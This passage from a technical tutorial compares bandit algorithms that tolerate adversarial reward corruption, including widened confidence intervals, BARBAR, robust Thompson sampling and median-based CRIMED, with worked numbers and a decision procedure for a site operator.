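*Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions* (Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme, 2018) starts from a learner called active arm elimination, which picks all arms in rotation and permanently drops an arm once its confidence interval lies entirely below another arm's. Because the learner decides on little data, an attacker who corrupts a few early rewards can get the best arm dropped.

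An attacker with a total budget of C can move the average of n rewards by at most C/n. The tolerant version therefore adds C/n to each interval's half-width, which for K arms and rewards between 0 and 1 becomes

√(ln(2KT/δ)/n) + C/n.

With high probability, each interval then contains the arm's true mean whatever the attacker does, and the learner never drops the best arm.

In the running example, β(n) from the homogeneity test can replace the first term. If we ignore random error, a learner that assumes C = 0 drops the nine inferior articles after 27 showings each. If it assumes C = 20, slightly more than the corruption Jun and colleagues' attack applies to the best article's rewards under UCB1, it needs 305 showings each, and the loss on clean data rises from about 49 to 549. In return, with 95% probability, no attacker with a budget of 20 can make the learner show any inferior article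 more than 606 times, so the loss under attack is at most about 1,090.

Wang, Zuo and colleagues (2024), in *Stochastic Bandits Robust to Adversarial Attacks*, proved that the regret of this learner is at most of order

Σᵢ ln T / Δᵢ + KC,

where the sum covers the inferior arms. The original bound had C/Δᵢ for each arm instead of C, which is far worse when gaps are small, although Lykouris and colleagues had remarked that the division by Δᵢ was unnecessary.

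No learner can avoid a loss of order KC if the attacker sees each choice. Suppose one arm always gives a small reward g, the others give 0, and the attacker replaces every g with 0. Each replacement uses g of the attacker's budget C, so the attacker can hide the good arm C/g times. To find it, the learner may have to try a large share of the K arms C/g times each, and it loses g on almost every try.

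The guarantee ends abruptly when the attacker changes the scores by a larger total than the learner assumed. If the learner assumes a total change of at most 20, the attacker can get the best article dropped immediately by subtracting 41 from its first score. If the site rejects scores outside 0 to 1, the attacker has to alter at least 103 scores, by a total of about 72.

### Further chances for arms that look poor

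Allowing for a large C is wasteful if there is no attack. Lykouris and colleagues reduce this waste by running two copies of the learner. The fast copy uses ordinary confidence intervals, and the slow copy chooses the arm in a random 1/C of the rounds. With C = 50, the slow copy gets about 200 of 10,000 visits and, on average, at most 1 unit of the corruption, so its intervals need little extra width. Whenever the slow copy drops an arm, the fast copy must drop it too.

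If C is unknown, the learner runs about log₂ T copies of the algorithm, each used half as often as the one before, so at least one is used rarely enough to tolerate the actual C. On clean data, the regret bound is larger than UCB's by a factor of order ln T. Under attack, the bound grows in proportion to KC/Δᵢ for each inferior arm, ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions* (Gupta, Koren and Talwar, 2019) removes this multiplication by 1/Δᵢ with a learner called BARBAR, which works in epochs of increasing length. Within an epoch, it picks arms at random with probabilities proportional to 1/Δ̂ᵢ², where Δ̂ᵢ is the arm's gap as estimated from the previous epoch alone. Even an arm that looks poor gets some picks in every epoch. Old corruption therefore soon loses its influence, and an attacker who wants to keep an arm's estimate low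 has to keep corrupting its rewards, using more corruption in each new epoch because the epoch is longer.

BARBAR's regret is at most of order KC plus roughly the ordinary regret on clean data, and the learner doesn't need to know C. But its constants make it unsuitable for short runs. With ten arms, 10,000 rounds and δ = 0.05, the published settings give a first epoch of about 102,000 rounds, during which BARBAR picks all arms equally often. In the running example it would never finish this epoch, and its regret would be about 1,800 even without an attack.

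### Whether the attacker sees the choice first

The layered learner and BARBAR both assume that the attacker must set the corrupted rewards for all arms before the learner draws one at random. The attacker may know each arm's probability of being drawn, but not which arm will be drawn. In this model, C is the sum over all rounds of the largest change to any arm's reward, including changes to rewards the learner never sees.

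Suppose a learner picks the best article in a random 1% of 10,000 visits, and an attacker wants to lower every score the learner receives from that article by 0.25. An attacker who must act before the learner chooses has to lower the article's score in all 10,000 visits, for a total change of 2,500. An attacker who sees the choice first only has to lower it in the 100 or so visits when the learner picks the article, for a total of about 25. With UCB1, the order makes little difference because the attacker can predict the next choice.

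An attacker who sees the learner's choice also makes a bound like BARBAR's impossible. Wang, Zuo and colleagues cite a result that if a learner's regret on clean data is R, some attack with total corruption of order R can make its regret linear. As in the attacks on UCB1, the attacker alters rewards only when the learner picks an arm other than the target. UCB1's regret on clean data is of order ln T, so it can't withstand budgets that grow faster than ln T. A learner that withstands every budget smaller than order √T must have regret of at least order √T on clean data.

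Click fraud, one of Lykouris and colleagues' motivating examples, fits the stronger attacker better, because a bot that triggers an advertisement and declines to click has already seen which advertisement the system chose. Xu, Wang and Singh (2024), in *Robust Thompson Sampling Algorithms Against Reward Poisoning Attacks*, make the same point about malicious users of recommendation systems.

Learners designed for adversarial bandits, where rewards need not follow any fixed distribution, don't solve the problem either. Their guarantees apply to the rewards they receive, so if the attacker makes the target arm best according to those rewards, a learner with low regret will mostly pick it. *Adversarial Attacks on Adversarial Bandits* (2023) proves that an attacker can make any learner with sublinear regret pick the target in all but o(T) of T rounds while changing the rewards by only o(T) in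 total.

### Guarantees when C is unknown

Wang, Zuo and colleagues offer two learners for use against an attacker who sees each choice, and neither needs to know the attacker's budget, C. The first works in phases that double in length, and it assumes a smaller budget in later phases. In early phases it assumes more corruption than there is, so it keeps the best arm. It may drop that arm in a later phase, but by then the remaining arms are nearly as good.

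The second learner runs copies of the widened-interval method with assumed budgets of 2, 4, 8 and so on, and uses a selection rule to learn which copy to follow. It has two versions with different bounds. Ignoring the number of arms and logarithmic factors, the phased learner has the best bound for C up to about T^(4/9), and one version of the second learner has a better bound for larger C.

Xu and colleagues adapt Thompson sampling instead. After picking an arm n times, their learner adds C̄/(n + 1) to its estimate of the arm's mean, where C̄ is the assumed budget. This bonus prevents an attacker who lowers an arm's rewards from making the learner underestimate it by much, and the bonus for an inferior arm shrinks as the learner keeps picking it. If C is unknown, they set C̄ to √(T ln K / K), which is 48 in the running example. On clean data, the bonus alone would keep the learner showing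 each inferior article roughly 230 times, for a total loss of about 420.

The table leaves out constants and logarithmic factors.

| Learner | Attacker sees the choice | C | Regret at most of order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Widened intervals | yes | known | Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ + KC |
| Layered copies | no | unknown | (1 + KC) Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ |
| BARBAR | no | unknown | Σᵢ 1/Δᵢ + KC |
| Phased elimination | yes | unknown | √(KT) + KC² |
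| Selection among budgets | yes | unknown | KC√T, or √(KC) · T^(2/3) |
| Robust Thompson sampling | yes | known | √(KT) + KC |
| Robust Thompson sampling | yes | unknown | √(KT) if C is below √(T/K), otherwise T |

These bounds are less useful in short runs than the formulas suggest. With ten arms and C = 20, KC² is 4,000, twice the most that the site in the running example could lose in total. The proof for robust Thompson sampling contains a constant above 10²⁹, which Xu and colleagues acknowledge is large.

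Even with a learner that works without knowing C, the operator can't determine from the records what C was. The attacked site and its honest twin produce the same records, yet C is zero at the honest site and grows by 0.25 with every visit to a non-target article at the attacked one. Regret is guaranteed to be low if C was low, but the operator can't use the rewards to put an upper limit on C, and so can't check whether that condition held.

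### A shift on every pull

A learner that tolerates corruption forces an attacker using a constant shift to change rewards by more in total, but it doesn't make the shift easier to detect. With the running example's shift of 0.25, an attacker facing UCB1 changes the best article's rewards by a total of about 58 over 10,000 visits. A learner with widened confidence intervals and an assumed corruption budget of 20 shows the article about 1,970 times before dropping it, and by then the changes total nearly 500.

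Each additional showing raises C by 0.25. This attack far exceeds the assumed budget, so the guarantee no longer applies, and the learner eventually drops the best article. A larger assumed budget would delay this, but if the learner kept sampling the article at a constant rate, C would grow in proportion to T, and the bound of order KC would exceed any possible loss.

In the matching case without poisoning, where that article's mean reward really is 0.45, this learner also shows it about 1,970 times, so its total reward is about 98 lower than if it had shown the target instead.

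### Experiments with tolerant learners

Xu and colleagues tested their learner on a problem with five arms and 5,000 rounds, using the attack by Jun and colleagues and an "oracle" attack. They repeated each experiment ten times. With C = 25, UCB and ordinary Thompson sampling rarely picked the best arm, while the robust version usually found it after an initial period. The robust learner's regret rose almost linearly with C when it was given the value of C. Without that value, its regret rose sharply beyond a threshold, as the theory predicts. The theoretical threshold for these settings is about 40, so the main comparison, at C = 25, was below it.

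They also tested a version for linear rewards that gives less weight to observations with unusual features. With C = 200, it still nearly always found the best arm, even when it didn't know C, although its guarantee for unknown C applies only up to about C = 71. The strong result may partly reflect the choice of attacks, which earlier researchers had developed against other learners. An attacker who knew the robust learner's rule might do more damage with the same budget.

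*Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) trains a learner against simulated attackers. In bandit experiments with 40% of steps poisoned, larger attack budgets raised the regret of ordinary Thompson sampling. Training against a weak attacker also seemed to help against attackers with three and five times its budget.

### Random errors of unlimited size

The total change is a poor measure when corruption is rare but enormous. In *CRIMED*, Agrawal, Mathieu and colleagues (2023) study a setting where each reward is independently corrupted with probability ε, and the false value can be anything. Their learner uses the median of each arm's observed rewards to estimate its mean. This works for normally distributed rewards because the mean and median are equal, and a few outliers hardly move the median, however large they are.

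In one experiment, three arms had mean rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5. False values replaced 1% of the rewards, centred on 10 for the two worse arms and −20 for the best. This lowered the best arm's average to 0.79, below both others. Over 10,000 rounds, repeated 100 times, an ordinary learner's regret grew linearly, while CRIMED's grew logarithmically. If a learner picks the best arm most of the time, C is about 2,100 here, which exceeds the largest possible expected loss of 2,000, so a guarantee based on C would be useless.

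Even with unlimited data, the median can't separate arms whose means are too close. For normal rewards, the gap must exceed

2σ Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1 − ε))),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. With σ = 0.1, this is about 0.0025 for ε = 1% and 0.086 for ε = 25%. It reaches the running example's gap of 0.2 at about 41%.

The operator also needs to know an upper limit on ε that is below one half. If half of all rewards could be false, an attacker could fill half of each arm's record with rewards typical of the other, making the two records indistinguishable. Agrawal and colleagues prove that without such a limit, no learner can guarantee logarithmic regret.

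CRIMED offers little protection against a targeted attack. In the running example, Jun and colleagues' attack on UCB1 alters only about 2% of all rewards, but these include nearly all the rewards for the best article, so that article's median reward is as false as its average.

### Defences that accept a small steady loss

Shiliang Zuo, who devised the attack on UCB that needs little corruption, also proposes two simple defences inspired by smoothed analysis and behavioural economics. Zuo proves that they achieve a competitive ratio arbitrarily close to 1. This ratio compares the learner's reward with the best it could have collected. According to Wang, Zuo and colleagues, researchers often use it when sublinear regret cannot be achieved.

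In the running example, a competitive ratio of 0.99 would mean losing 70 out of 7,000, much less than the tolerant learners lose. But the loss grows with the number of visits, reaching 7,000 after a million visits. A ratio close to 1 is therefore most attractive for short runs, or where a loss of 1% is acceptable indefinitely.

### A decision procedure

The choice between testing and tolerance depends heavily on the length of the run. Over 10,000 visits, a learner with widened intervals and an assumed budget of 20 loses about 515 more than UCB1 on clean data, but at least 900 less under an undetected attack within that budget. It is the better choice only if the probability of such an attack exceeds about 36%. Over a million visits, the tolerant learner's losses stay about the same, while UCB1 loses nearly 200,000 under an undetected attack. The tolerant learner is then the better choice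 even if the probability of an attack is only 0.25%.

An operator can work through the decision in this order:

1. Find out whether audits are possible. If the operator can verify rewards by a route that the attacker can't influence, the learner should rely on them. In the running example, the 12 verified scores per article needed to identify the best one cost about 22 in lost reward, plus the cost of verification.

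2. Establish the range of valid rewards and reject anything outside it. Without a range, a single extreme value can defeat a learner with widened intervals. If extreme values are common but random, and the operator can limit their frequency, a learner based on medians is more suitable.

3. Estimate the largest plausible C from what the attacker can reach, not from the rewards. For example, if an attacker controls at most 30 accounts, each account can rate once and ratings lie between 0 and 1, then altering those ratings gives C of at most 30.

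4. Check whether the learner can tolerate that C. In the running example, the guarantee for widened intervals is useful only up to about C = 40. From about C = 80, the learner drops no articles within 10,000 visits even on clean data. If C could be larger, an ordinary learner with tests is the better choice for a run of this length. If there is no credible limit on C, a learner designed for unknown C is worth considering only in a much longer run.

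5. Compare the cost of false alarms with the cost of tolerance. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, a false alarm would have to cost more than 10,000 to outweigh the extra 515, and the site earns only about 7,000 in the whole run. False alarms matter more when honest means drift, but tolerance covers only brief disturbances of this kind. An article whose mean falls steadily from 0.7 to 0.4 over 2,000 showings departs from its original mean by a total of 300, far more than the learner can absorb.

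If the budget allows, the operator can also run the tests on a tolerant learner. This learner shows each inferior article about 305 times instead of 19, so the tests have much more data on the articles whose rewards an attacker is most likely to alter.
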